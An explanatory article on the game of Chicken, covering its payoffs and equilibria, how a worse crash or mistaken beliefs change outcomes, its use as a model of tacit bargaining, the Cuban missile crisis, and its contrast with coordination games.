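# The game of Chicken as a model of bargaining without communication

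## What is the game of Chicken, and how is it analysed?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses face and is the "chicken", but if neither swerves, they collide. Economists and political scientists use the game as a simple model of similar standoffs, such as nuclear crises, territorial disputes and bargaining between parties who cannot talk. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether very capable AI systems might fail to reach a deal.

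In the formal version, each driver chooses once between Swerve (give way) and Straight (hold firm), without knowing what the other has decided. This leaves out much of the real dare, including the gradual approach and the last-second glance at the other car. The two drivers' choices give four possible outcomes, shown in the table. The first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff and the second is Driver 2's.

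| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1: Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything that matters to that player, including pride and injury. The four payoffs are W = 7 for winning, C = 6 for the compromise in which both swerve, Y = 2 for yielding alone, and X = 0 for the crash. Any numbers make a game of Chicken as long as W > C > Y > X. Zero is only the lowest point on this scale and does not mean that a crash is harmless; adding 50 to every payoff would change nobody's decision. These payoffs, which the mathematician Robert Aumann also used in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), will serve as the running example.

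Swapping the last two letters turns Chicken into a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for the economics prize that the two men shared that year, presents Chicken as a dispute over territory. Two countries each decide whether to mobilise, and war is the worst result for both. But some states would rather fight than suffer the humiliation of standing by, and for them the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising X from 0 to 3 in the table has the same effect. Straight then gives each driver a higher payoff whatever the other does (7 against 6, or 3 against 2), so both go Straight. In Chicken, each driver's best move depends on what the other will do, so each has to guess.

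### Where the game comes from

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) used the game of Chicken to criticise nuclear "brinkmanship", the policy of pressing a confrontation to the edge of war, which he associated with the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Russell observed that people think the game "decadent and immoral" when boys risk their own lives playing it, yet admire the courage of statesmen on their own side who risk hundreds of millions of other people's lives. He presented the game as folly and did not specify payoffs or solve it.

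Game theorists gave the game its payoffs. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, credits Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND think-tank, with developing Chicken as a model of nuclear deterrence. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who became a leading figure in peace research, published a study of the game with Albert Chammah in 1966. He taught it for decades using two drivers, Sam and Ivan, who each got 10 for winning, 1 if both swerved, −10 for yielding alone and −100 for a crash. In the 1970s, biologists arrived at the same structure in a different way. They call it Hawk-Dove, a contest between two animals over something only one can have.

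### Best responses and equilibrium

We can analyse the game by finding each driver's best response, which is the action that gives the highest payoff against a given choice by the other driver. If Driver 2 goes Straight, Driver 1 gets 2 from Swerve and 0 from Straight, so Driver 1 should swerve. If Driver 2 swerves, Driver 1 gets 6 from Swerve and 7 from Straight, so Driver 1 should go Straight. Driver 2 faces the same payoffs, so each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does.

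In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash (1951) set out the idea in *Non-Cooperative Games* for players who act independently, "without collaboration or communication", as the two drivers do. Two cells of the table are Nash equilibria. In one, Driver 1 goes Straight and Driver 2 swerves. If only Driver 1 switched, their payoff would fall from 7 to 6, and if only Driver 2 switched, theirs would fall from 2 to 0. In the other, the roles are reversed and the same reasoning applies. Game theorists call these pure equilibria because neither driver chooses at random.

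The crash fails the test, since either driver could go from 0 to 2 by swerving. The outcome in which both swerve also fails, even though it has the highest total in the table (12, against 9 for a win and a loss) and most people would consider it the sensible result. Each driver could turn a 6 into a 7 by going Straight while the other swerves, so the more confident Driver 1 becomes that Driver 2 will swerve, the more reason Driver 1 has to go Straight.

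Rapoport nevertheless showed his students a way to defend mutual swerving. In Simpson's account, each driver picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The worst payoff is 2 for Swerve and 0 for Straight, so both drivers swerve. Simpson calls this "a perfectly rational solution", which seems too generous. Maximin makes sense against an opponent who gains exactly what the player loses, because such an opponent will inflict the worst result. In Chicken the worst result for one driver is also the worst for the other, so neither wants to cause it. The rule also fails when drivers expect each other to follow it, because a driver who knows that the other will swerve should go Straight.

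### The mixed equilibrium

In each pure equilibrium, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, even though the game's payoffs are symmetric. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. In Chicken, both drivers behave the same way in such an equilibrium. If both always swerve or both always go straight, either driver would do better by switching, so they must choose at random. An equilibrium in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed equilibrium.

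To find it, let p be the probability that Driver 2 swerves. Driver 1 can then expect

- from Swerve: pC + (1 − p)Y
- from Straight: pW + (1 − p)X

If either figure is larger, Driver 1 should simply take that action every time. Driver 1 is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, and setting them equal gives p(W − C) = (1 − p)(Y − X). On the left is the extra payoff from going Straight against a driver who swerves, weighted by how likely that is. On the right is the weighted loss from going Straight against a driver who does too. Solving for p:

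p = (Y − X) / ((W − C) + (Y − X))

In the running example, W − C is 1 and Y − X is 2, so p is 2/3. By the same calculation, Driver 1 must also swerve with probability 2/3. Since the two choose independently, both swerve with probability 4/9, exactly one swerves with probability 4/9, and they crash with probability 1/9. Swerving gives each driver an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Going Straight must give the same payoff, and 7 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 is also 14/3.

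In the formula, Driver 2's probability of swerving depends only on Driver 1's payoffs, because it must keep Driver 1 indifferent between swerving and driving straight. This is hard to see in the table because the two drivers' payoffs are symmetric. If winning became more valuable to Driver 1 alone, Driver 2 would swerve less often in the new mixed equilibrium and Driver 1 would behave exactly as before. Neither driver has a positive reason to swerve two times in three, since any mixture gives the same expected payoff against an opponent who does so.

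Swerving with probability 2/3 can be interpreted in three ways. The economist Eric van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives two. In the first, the driver deliberately randomises, though few people approaching a collision do this. In the second, the probability is the opponent's assessment. Driver 2 may already have decided firmly, and 2/3 is how likely Driver 1 thinks Driver 2 is to swerve. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, sets out a third interpretation, which replaces the single driver with a population. Two thirds of its members always swerve, one third never do, and nobody knows which kind they are facing. The arithmetic is the same under all three, but the second is the most useful for a one-off standoff because it treats the probabilities as the players' beliefs about each other, which can be wrong.

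### What a worse crash does

In the running example, a driver's payoff from crashing is only 2 lower than from yielding, which is a small difference for a head-on collision. The table below shows the results of the formula with X set to −100. The last two rows instead change the payoffs for yielding and for winning, one at a time.

| Payoffs | Each driver swerves with probability | Probability of a crash | Each driver expects |
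|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2/3 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| X = −100 | 102/103 | 1/10,609 | 5.96 |
| Y = 4 | 4/5 | 1/25 | 5.60 |
| W = 10 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3.33 |

Making the crash far worse leaves both drivers better off in the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each driver must be indifferent between swerving and going Straight. With a much worse crash, this is only possible if the other driver is almost certain to swerve, so p must be very close to 1. Both drivers therefore swerve nearly always, and their expected payoff rises towards the 6 they would each get if both always swerved.

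The drivers still gain overall in the harsher game, even though its rare crashes are much worse. Compared with yielding alone, a crash lowers each driver's payoff by 2 in the running example and by 102 in the harsher game. Multiplying these losses by the chance of a crash gives an expected loss of about 0.22 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. The chance of a crash is the square of each driver's chance of going Straight, so here it falls much faster than the damage grows.

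The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. The textbook chapter *Mixed Strategies* works through a version with payoffs of 1 for winning, 0 for both swerving, −1 for yielding and −4 for the crash, and finds that each driver swerves with probability 3/4. The glossary entry *Game of Chicken* (2006) has the same first three payoffs but −100 for the crash. With those payoffs, the formula gives a 99/100 probability that each driver swerves, and the chance of a crash falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 10,000.

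The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes from its two-country example that limiting the winner's gain reduces the risk of war, but that improving the loser's position matters just as much. The lower rows of the table show both effects in the running example. Raising the payoff for yielding from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of a crash from 1/9 to 1/25. Raising the prize for winning to 10 instead increases that chance to 4/9 and lowers each driver's expected payoff. Each driver still wins two times in nine.

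All of this describes equilibrium play, in which each driver's belief about the other is correct. A payoff of −100 makes swerving more common only if each driver predicts the other's behaviour accurately and responds to that prediction. Aumann opens his paper by asking why players should do so. Player 1 has reason to play their part only if they believe Player 2 will, which makes sense only if Player 2 believes the same of Player 1, and so on. He says this will sound to many readers like "a plain old circular argument". Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player somehow knows what strategies the others are using, but he finds that assumption rather restrictive, and it is very restrictive for two strangers in cars.

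A small error in the drivers' beliefs can make a crash certain, rather than just slightly more likely. In the running example, suppose each driver believes the other will swerve with probability 3/4, a little above the equilibrium probability of 2/3. Swerve then has an expected payoff of 6 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5, and Straight has an expected payoff of 7 × 3/4 = 5.25. Both drivers therefore choose Straight and crash. Each gets 0, although each expected 5.25 and responded sensibly to their own belief.

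Making the crash worse has two opposing effects. With X at 0, Straight is worth choosing for anyone who thinks the other driver is more than 66.7% likely to swerve. With X at −100, the threshold rises to about 99.03%. A driver who is unsure what the other will do will stay well below that and swerve, which makes the game safer without requiring anyone to compute an equilibrium. But a driver may also reason that the other is bound to swerve, because nobody in their right mind would risk −100. If both reason this way and put the probability at 99.5%, less than half a percentage point above the threshold, each expects about 6.47 from Straight and 5.98 from Swerve, so both drive straight and crash.

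Errors in the other direction do no such harm. If each driver puts the other's chance of swerving at 95%, both swerve and get 6, which is more than the mixed equilibrium offers. By being too pessimistic about each other, they reach the compromise that was not stable under correct beliefs. Drivers who discovered their mistake would have a reason to go Straight next time.

### Pareto efficiency and equilibrium selection

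An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Every cell in the payoff table is efficient except the crash, which is worse for both drivers than any other cell. The outcome 7, 2 is efficient because moving to the compromise would raise the loser's payoff from 2 to 6 but lower the winner's from 7 to 6. An efficient outcome need not be fair or have the largest total payoff.

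The mixed equilibrium is inefficient too. Each driver expects a payoff of 14/3 from it, but each would get 6 if both swerved. The two pure equilibria are efficient but give the drivers unequal payoffs. Both drivers swerving is efficient and gives them equal payoffs, but it is not an equilibrium.

Chicken has three equilibria, so knowing that the players will reach one of them does not tell either driver what to do. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. It is acute in Chicken because if each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they like best, both go Straight and crash. Nash called a game solvable only if players could draw their strategies from different equilibria and still end up in an equilibrium, so Chicken is not solvable in his sense.

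Van Damme explains that one of Nash's arguments for equilibrium started from the idea that a rational prediction should be unique, and that players who know the prediction should not want to depart from it. When a game has several equilibria, this argument needs a further rule for choosing one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked out such a rule in 1988. They required the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, so a symmetric game must have a symmetric solution. In Chicken, the only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, which has a one in nine chance of a crash.

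Thomas Schelling, the economist who won the 2005 prize for his work on conflict, thought that real people do better by using what the mathematics leaves out. Even a tiny difference between the players may be enough for both to see who will hold firm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences finds the pure equilibria plausible where the two sides have some means of coordinating on one of them, and the mixed equilibrium more plausible where they share no principle for doing so. The payoff table doesn't show which of these circumstances a given pair of players is in. Schelling regarded this as a question for experiment, and compared trying to settle it by deduction with trying to prove that a joke is funny.

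## Why is Chicken used as a model of bargaining?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used the word "bargaining" more broadly than most people do. He argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends heavily on what the other side decides. The two sides oppose each other but share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, such as a war that ruins both. They may bargain explicitly, such as by offering a concession, or through their actions, such as by occupying or evacuating territory. Strikes and price wars are also bargaining in this sense.

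Four years earlier, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) had focused on the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. He set aside the part in which people look for arrangements that suit everyone, such as an insurer paying cash instead of repairing a client's car. One of his examples is two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for only one. Each driver would rather the other backed up, but neither wants a collision.

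Haggling over a price has the same difficulty as Chicken. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. But at $18,000 the buyer would have paid more and the seller would have taken less, and each knows this about the other. At any price, at least one of them could hold out for a better one in the hope that the other gives way. Each concedes only after deciding that the other won't, and because both reason this way, "there is no resting place," as Schelling put it.

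Schelling called bargaining tacit when "communication is incomplete or impossible". The definition comes from a chapter of his 1960 book that shares its title with his earlier article, *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957). His cases include armies that keep a war limited without negotiating, drivers jockeying in a traffic jam, and neighbours who are not on speaking terms. Tacit bargaining also covers people who could talk but refuse to, or who would not trust any agreement they reached. Communication can be incomplete even between two governments that exchange letters every day, because each still has to guess what the other will finally do. Schelling thought much of the same logic applies even to open negotiation, which ends only when neither side expects the other to retreat any further.

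### From dividing 100 to playing Chicken

In 1953, Nash proposed a simple model of bargaining now known as the Nash demand game. As Rong and Roy describe it, two players simultaneously make demands, and each receives what they demanded if both demands can be met. If they are dividing 100, for example, both get what they asked for when their demands add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise.

Every exact split of the 100 is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Player 1 demands 70 and Player 2 demands 30. If Player 1 demanded more, the total would exceed 100 and Player 1 would get nothing. Demanding less would mean getting less. The same is true for Player 2, and for any other split, such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand 100 and get nothing, since neither can gain by demanding less while the other demands everything. The equilibrium condition alone therefore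 barely narrows down how the players will divide the 100.

This becomes Chicken if each player can demand only 60 or 40 and they split any remainder equally. If both demand 40, the remaining 20 is split and each gets 50.

| | Player 2 demands 40 | Player 2 demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Player 1 demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are W = 60, C = 50, Y = 40 and X = 0, so they satisfy W > C > Y > X, the order that defines Chicken. Demanding 60 corresponds to Straight and demanding 40 to Swerve. In the mixed equilibrium, each player demands 40 with probability (40 − 0) / ((60 − 50) + (40 − 0)) = 0.8 and has an expected payoff of 48. Both players demand 60 and "crash" with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or in 4% of plays.

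Connell and Rasmusen's *Splitting a Pie* gives general formulas for such equilibria, which it calls "Hawk-Dove" after the biologists' version of the game. If the low demand is a fraction a of the total and the high demand is the rest, each player makes the low demand with probability 2a, and bargaining breaks down with probability (1 − 2a)². Each player's expected share is 2a(1 − a). The table below applies these formulas to three pairs of demands.

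| Permitted demands | Each player makes the low demand with probability | Probability of breakdown | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 0.8 | 4% | 48 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.6 | 16% | 42 |
| 90 and 10 | 0.2 | 64% | 18 |

Moving the demands further apart makes winning more valuable and yielding worse, so bargaining is more likely to break down, just as the two drivers were more likely to crash. With demands of 90 and 10, breakdown is the most common result.

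The game also depends on what happens to the remainder. If players received only what they asked for, two demands of 40 would give each player 40 and waste the other 20. A player who yielded would then get 40 whatever the other did, so C would equal Y and the game would no longer quite be Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each player would make the low demand two times in three, and bargaining would break down one time in nine. Connell and Rasmusen find it strange for successful bargainers to leave part of the pie unclaimed, and they prefer rules that divide all of it.

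### The missing middle

An even split is an equilibrium in the full demand game but not in Chicken, which restricts the players to two demands. Both players can still get 50 by yielding, but if one yields, the other does better by not yielding, as with the two drivers.

This changes if the players may also ask for 50. Suppose both do. A player who switches to 60 gets nothing, because the demands then total 110. A player who switches to 40 gets 45, which is the 40 plus half of the remaining 10. Both switches leave the player with less than 50, so the fair division is now stable. The two equilibria with demands of 60 and 40 remain, so the players still have to select one equilibrium, but they can now select one that most people would recognise as fair.

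Schelling put the full game to 40 people, asking each to write down a claim on $100. Thirty-six claimed $50, and two others claimed $49 and $49.99. If we paired the 40 at random, at least nine pairs in ten would reach an agreement. Schelling called his sample unscientific, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that dividing money is naturally a game of Chicken. Why people settle on $50 is a question about focal points, the outcomes that stand out to everyone.

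The dynamite trucks fit Chicken better, because neither truck can back up halfway. Anyone who models a dispute as Chicken assumes it is more like the trucks than the $100, and this assumption needs justifying. One possible justification comes from Connell and Rasmusen, who treat the demands as a metaphor for how "tough" each negotiator chooses to be. Two tough negotiators fail to agree, while two soft ones share the pie and might each regret not having been tougher. This makes it more plausible that compromise is unstable, but only if a negotiator cannot choose to be moderately tough.

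### What simultaneous choice means

In a simultaneous game, neither player's choice can depend on the other's, because neither knows the other's choice when making its own. One side could choose its demand on Monday and the other on Friday, and the payoff table and equilibria would be the same as long as the second side did not yet know the first side's demand.

The players may also be able to talk beforehand. They can threaten, plead and promise for weeks, and the game is still simultaneous if each has to make the final decision without seeing the other's. In Schelling's example, a buyer and a seller bargain by post, and each can make an offer final by signing it. Because a signed letter takes time to arrive, each may sign before learning what the other has signed. If their final offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though every letter arrives. Some bargainers might even prefer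 not to know what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes AI agents that can close the channel through which they would learn of each other's commitments.

Letting one player see the other's demand changes the result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of the 100 and the other accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the money will accept any positive amount, so the proposer can ask for nearly everything. Similarly, when the possible demands are 60 and 40, a player who sees that the other has demanded 60 will ask for 40 rather than get nothing, so the players never crash.

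In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one, but the pie shrinks with each refusal. Suppose it shrinks by a tenth each time, and let x be the percentage of the pie that the player making the offer can secure. A responder who refuses can secure x percent of the smaller pie in the next round, which equals 0.9x percent of the current pie. The proposer must therefore offer the responder 0.9x percent to be accepted at once. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so 1.9x = 100, which gives the proposer about 52.6 percent and the responder about 47.4 percent. This assumes that neither player believes threats the other would have no reason to carry out. Under that assumption, the model has a single equilibrium, close to an even split, and the players always agree.

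Dutta (2023) notes that most models of negotiation over time build on either Rubinstein's work or a model of reputation by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. He treats Schelling's work, which views bargaining as a struggle between the players, as a third approach. Chicken fits this third approach because it has no procedure of offers that would lead the players to a division, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do.

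### What happens after a breakdown

People who make incompatible demands usually get another chance to bargain. *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining* (Kambe, 2013) models this with some players who are "chicken types". They give in at once to an incompatible demand, unless doing so would leave them with less than their minimum. If neither player is a chicken type, they bargain again, at a cost, and the lower of the two demands roughly determines how they finally divide the pie.

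The crash payoff then stands for whatever follows a failure to agree, which may be more haggling, a court case or a war. Suppose that a breakdown in the 60-and-40 game leads to a settlement worth 30 to each player after costs. By the formula, each player makes the low demand only half the time, so a quarter of plays end in breakdown. Each expects 45, down from 48 when a breakdown left them with nothing. If the later settlement were worth more than 40 to each player, demanding 60 would always be better than yielding, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

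Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* puts a contest much like Chicken inside a longer negotiation. Two players first make demands. If these are incompatible, each player then decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stick to their own demand or accept the other's offer. Accepting reduces a player's payoff by an amount that neither player knew when making the demands. If both stick, there is no agreement. Under certain technical assumptions, disagreement does not occur in equilibrium when both players would lose the same amount by backing down. The players can take the risk of a crash in the second stage into account when they choose their demands, so a crash need not happen.

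Side payments can remove the problem. In the running example, suppose the drivers can transfer payoffs like money and sign an enforceable agreement that anyone who goes Straight while the other swerves must pay the other 2. Winning is then worth 5 and yielding alone is worth 4. Swerve now gives a higher payoff than Straight whatever the other driver does (6 against 5, or 4 against 0), so both swerve, and parties who can enforce such a contract are not really playing Chicken.

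In the game, each player knows the other's payoffs. In practice, a negotiator rarely knows how badly a breakdown would hurt the other side, and has good reason to hide how badly it would hurt their own. The game also leaves out time, so neither player can learn about the other by watching how long they hold out. Both simplifications matter a great deal in the crisis that people most often describe as a game of Chicken.

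### The Cuban missile crisis

Many analysts have treated the Cuban missile crisis as a classic case of nuclear Chicken, as Brams (2001) notes in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would ship the missiles home. UMBC's *Take-Home Midterm Assignment* (2010), a set of model answers for a politics course, treats every international crisis as a "Generic Bargaining (or Chicken) Game".

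Brams sets out the Chicken version as follows, where 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is the United States' ranking.

| | Soviet Union withdraws missiles | Soviet Union keeps missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States blockades** | 3, 3 (compromise) | 2, 4 (Soviet victory) |
| **United States launches air strike** | 4, 2 (American victory) | 1, 1 (nuclear war) |

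The strongest evidence for this reading is that the two leaders knew little about each other's decisions, although they wrote to each other throughout the crisis. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010), Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters. On 24 October Khrushchev wrote to condemn the blockade, and Kennedy concluded that the Soviet ships would try to break through it. But Khrushchev had ordered them to turn back before he sent the letter. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, described the two sides as "eyeball to eyeball", although the ships had turned back more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line.

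The Americans also didn't know about Moscow's other decisions. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, report that the Presidium, the Soviet Union's top governing body, decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it also meant to "look around" for a better deal. The two governments were bargaining tacitly, in Schelling's sense, as well as by letter.

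The actual outcome is harder to reconcile with Chicken. The United States blockaded and the Soviet Union withdrew, which puts the crisis in the compromise cell, where neither player should want to stay. In the table, the United States prefers an air strike once the Soviet Union has agreed to withdraw. That fits the preferences of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, better than Kennedy's. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to strike after Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, but Kennedy welcomed the announcement and did not attack.

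The crisis also ended in a trade, which the leaders reached through offers and counter-offers. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. The next day he also publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, answered the earlier, milder offer and insisted that work on the Cuban bases stop first. His brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as the Soviet Union never mentioned it in public. These missiles were obsolete and Washington already wanted to replace them, so the United States gave up little. None of this bargaining is possible in a game where each side chooses once between two actions.

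It is less clear how much the private offer mattered. Dixit and colleagues report that Khrushchev had decided to back down before it reached him, which makes the ending look more like one driver swerving. But *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962) begins by acknowledging Kennedy's message of the day before, so Khrushchev was at least answering an offer when he announced his decision.

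In Dixit and colleagues' version of Chicken, each side chooses whether to concede or defy every day for thirteen days, instead of only once. If both defy, there is a chance of catastrophe that day, which they raise from 1% on the first day to 100% on the last. Winning is worth 1 to each side and losing is worth −1. Each side knows how much a catastrophe would harm it, but knows only that the harm to the other side would be between 0 and 10.

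The choice on the last day is much like the one facing the two drivers. If q is the probability that the other side concedes, a side should concede when its loss from a catastrophe would exceed 1 + q / (1 − q). When q is one half, this threshold is 2. On earlier days a catastrophe is less likely, so a side with a moderate potential loss can wait a little longer. The sides with the most to lose concede first, so each day that the opponent holds out is evidence that it is tough. By the last two days, only sides with a potential loss below 1.8 are still holding out, and those with a potential loss below 1 never concede.

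In the model, the risk of disaster on Saturday 27 October is nearly 50%, and the cumulative risk rises to nearly 60% as each day passes without a concession. The three economists stress that their inputs are informed guesses, and the Saturday figure depends heavily on the risk they assumed for that day. Kennedy's estimates were lower, at 20% when the blockade began and, by a later account, "between one out of three and even". Ellsberg, who had helped to introduce Chicken into the study of deterrence, was in one of the working groups during the crisis. He and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, because they expected a rational Khrushchev to give way to a much stronger opponent. He later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because the leaders had been losing control of events.

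That loss of control is the best reason to doubt that two players in a game of Chicken can represent the crisis. The American navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, despite instructions to act more gently. On 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and had an American spy plane shot down. The same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo when American ships challenged it. In Chicken, the players crash only if both choose to go Straight, but in October 1962 a war could have started even after both leaders had decided to avoid one. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the crisis was a game among many people, loosely grouped into two coalitions. Their version of Chicken accounts for this by including a daily risk of war that neither leader could control except by conceding.

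## How does Chicken differ from a plain coordination problem?

In a coordination problem, people who want the same thing have to make their actions fit together. Chicken is partly like this. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and each had to act without knowing what the other had decided. How much of Chicken is coordination depends on what we think the players are trying to coordinate on. Comparing it with four other two-player games helps to clarify this.

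### Four neighbouring games

In the tables below, payoffs in bold mark the pure equilibria.

In pure coordination, the players have identical interests. Two drivers meet on a narrow dirt road, and each has to pull over to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass safely. Otherwise they collide.

| Pure coordination | Driver 2: left | Driver 2: right |
|---|---|---|
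| Driver 1: left | **8, 8** | 0, 0 |
| Driver 1: right | 0, 0 | **8, 8** |

In a plain coordination problem, such as two approaching drivers choosing a side of the road, neither driver cares which side they use. In the mixed equilibrium, each picks a side by tossing a coin, so they collide half the time. If one driver called out a side, they would avoid the collision.

The Stag Hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone.

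| Stag Hunt | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | **6, 6** | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | **3, 3** |

Both hunters would rather share the stag, so they agree about the best outcome, but they may not reach it because a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. With these payoffs, a hunter should go after the stag only if the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes after the stag with 50% probability.

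The Prisoner's Dilemma, as before, is the running example with the crash payoff X raised from 0 to 3.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1: Straight | 7, 2 | **3, 3** |

Both drivers prefer a payoff of 6 to a payoff of 3, just as both hunters prefer the stag to a hare. But confidence in the other player solves only the hunters' problem, because a driver who is certain that the other will swerve still does better by going Straight.

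In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend an evening together but disagree about where. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses a version called Bach or Stravinsky, in which the two prefer different concerts. The payoffs of 7 and 2 here come from the running example.

| Battle of the Sexes | Friend 2: Bach | Friend 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1: Bach | **7, 2** | 0, 0 |
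| Friend 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | **2, 7** |

The friends miss each other if both hold out for their own favourite or both give way. Friend 1 is indifferent between the concerts when Friend 2 goes to Bach with a probability q such that 7q = 2(1 − q), so q = 2/9. In the mixed equilibrium, each friend therefore holds out with probability 7/9. They end up apart about 65% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 1.56.

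### Matching and mismatching

Of the four, Battle of the Sexes looks most like Chicken. Both games have two pure equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Renaming the actions removes the obvious difference between the games, which is that the friends want to do the same thing and the drivers want to do different things. Many textbooks call Chicken an anti-coordination game because of this difference.

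Suppose each driver chooses who should go first. For Driver 1, "1 first" means Straight and "2 first" means Swerve. For Driver 2, the meanings are reversed.

| Chicken, renamed | Driver 2: "1 first" (Swerve) | Driver 2: "2 first" (Straight) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: "1 first" (Straight) | **7, 2** | 0, 0 |
| Driver 1: "2 first" (Swerve) | 6, 6 | **2, 7** |

The moves in Chicken can be relabeled so that the drivers want to match, and the game stays the same. Relabeling can also make matching moves in a pure coordination game differ. When two drivers meet on a dirt road and both pull over to their own left, they make the same move, but by compass direction one moves east and the other west.

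The renamed table differs from Battle of the Sexes only in the cell where both players give way. Drivers who both give way get 6 each, while friends who both do so get 0 each because they sit alone at the concerts they like less.

That one cell changes whether the player who gives way gains from settling the matter. In the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes, each friend expects 1.56, so even the friend who goes along with the other's choice gains by settling, because they get 2. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each driver expects 4.67, so a driver would rather leave the matter unsettled than agree to yield and get 2.

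In every game of Chicken, a driver's average payoff in the mixed equilibrium is higher than Y, the payoff from swerving when the other driver goes straight. A driver who swerves sometimes gets Y, but gets the higher payoff C when the other driver swerves too. In the coordination problem, where two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones, a friend who gives way gets 2 if the other does not and 0 if both do, so the average is below 2. The possibility that both give way also makes talk less useful in Chicken, because a driver who intends to swerve doesn't want the other to know it, while a friend who is going to the Bach concert does.

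### Three meanings of coordination

Someone who calls Chicken a coordination problem may have any of three goals in mind. The table shows how often the drivers achieve each one in the mixed equilibrium of the running example.

| What the drivers achieve | Outcomes that count | How often | Can one driver guarantee it? | Stable once both expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the crash | Any except the crash | 8/9 | Yes, by swerving | Depends on the outcome |
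| Settling who yields | Exactly one swerves | 4/9 | No | Yes |
| Reaching the compromise | Both swerve | 4/9 | No | No |

Avoiding a crash in Chicken takes hardly any coordination, because either driver can prevent it by swerving, whatever the other does. When two drivers meet on a dirt road and each must choose left or right, neither choice is safer until they know what the other will do. Drivers who crash in Chicken each had a safe option and passed it up in the hope of a better outcome.

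The problem of who yields in Chicken resembles Battle of the Sexes. Each driver needs to predict what the other will do, and once both expect Driver 2 to yield, neither has a reason to deviate from that outcome. But each driver wants the other to be the one who yields.

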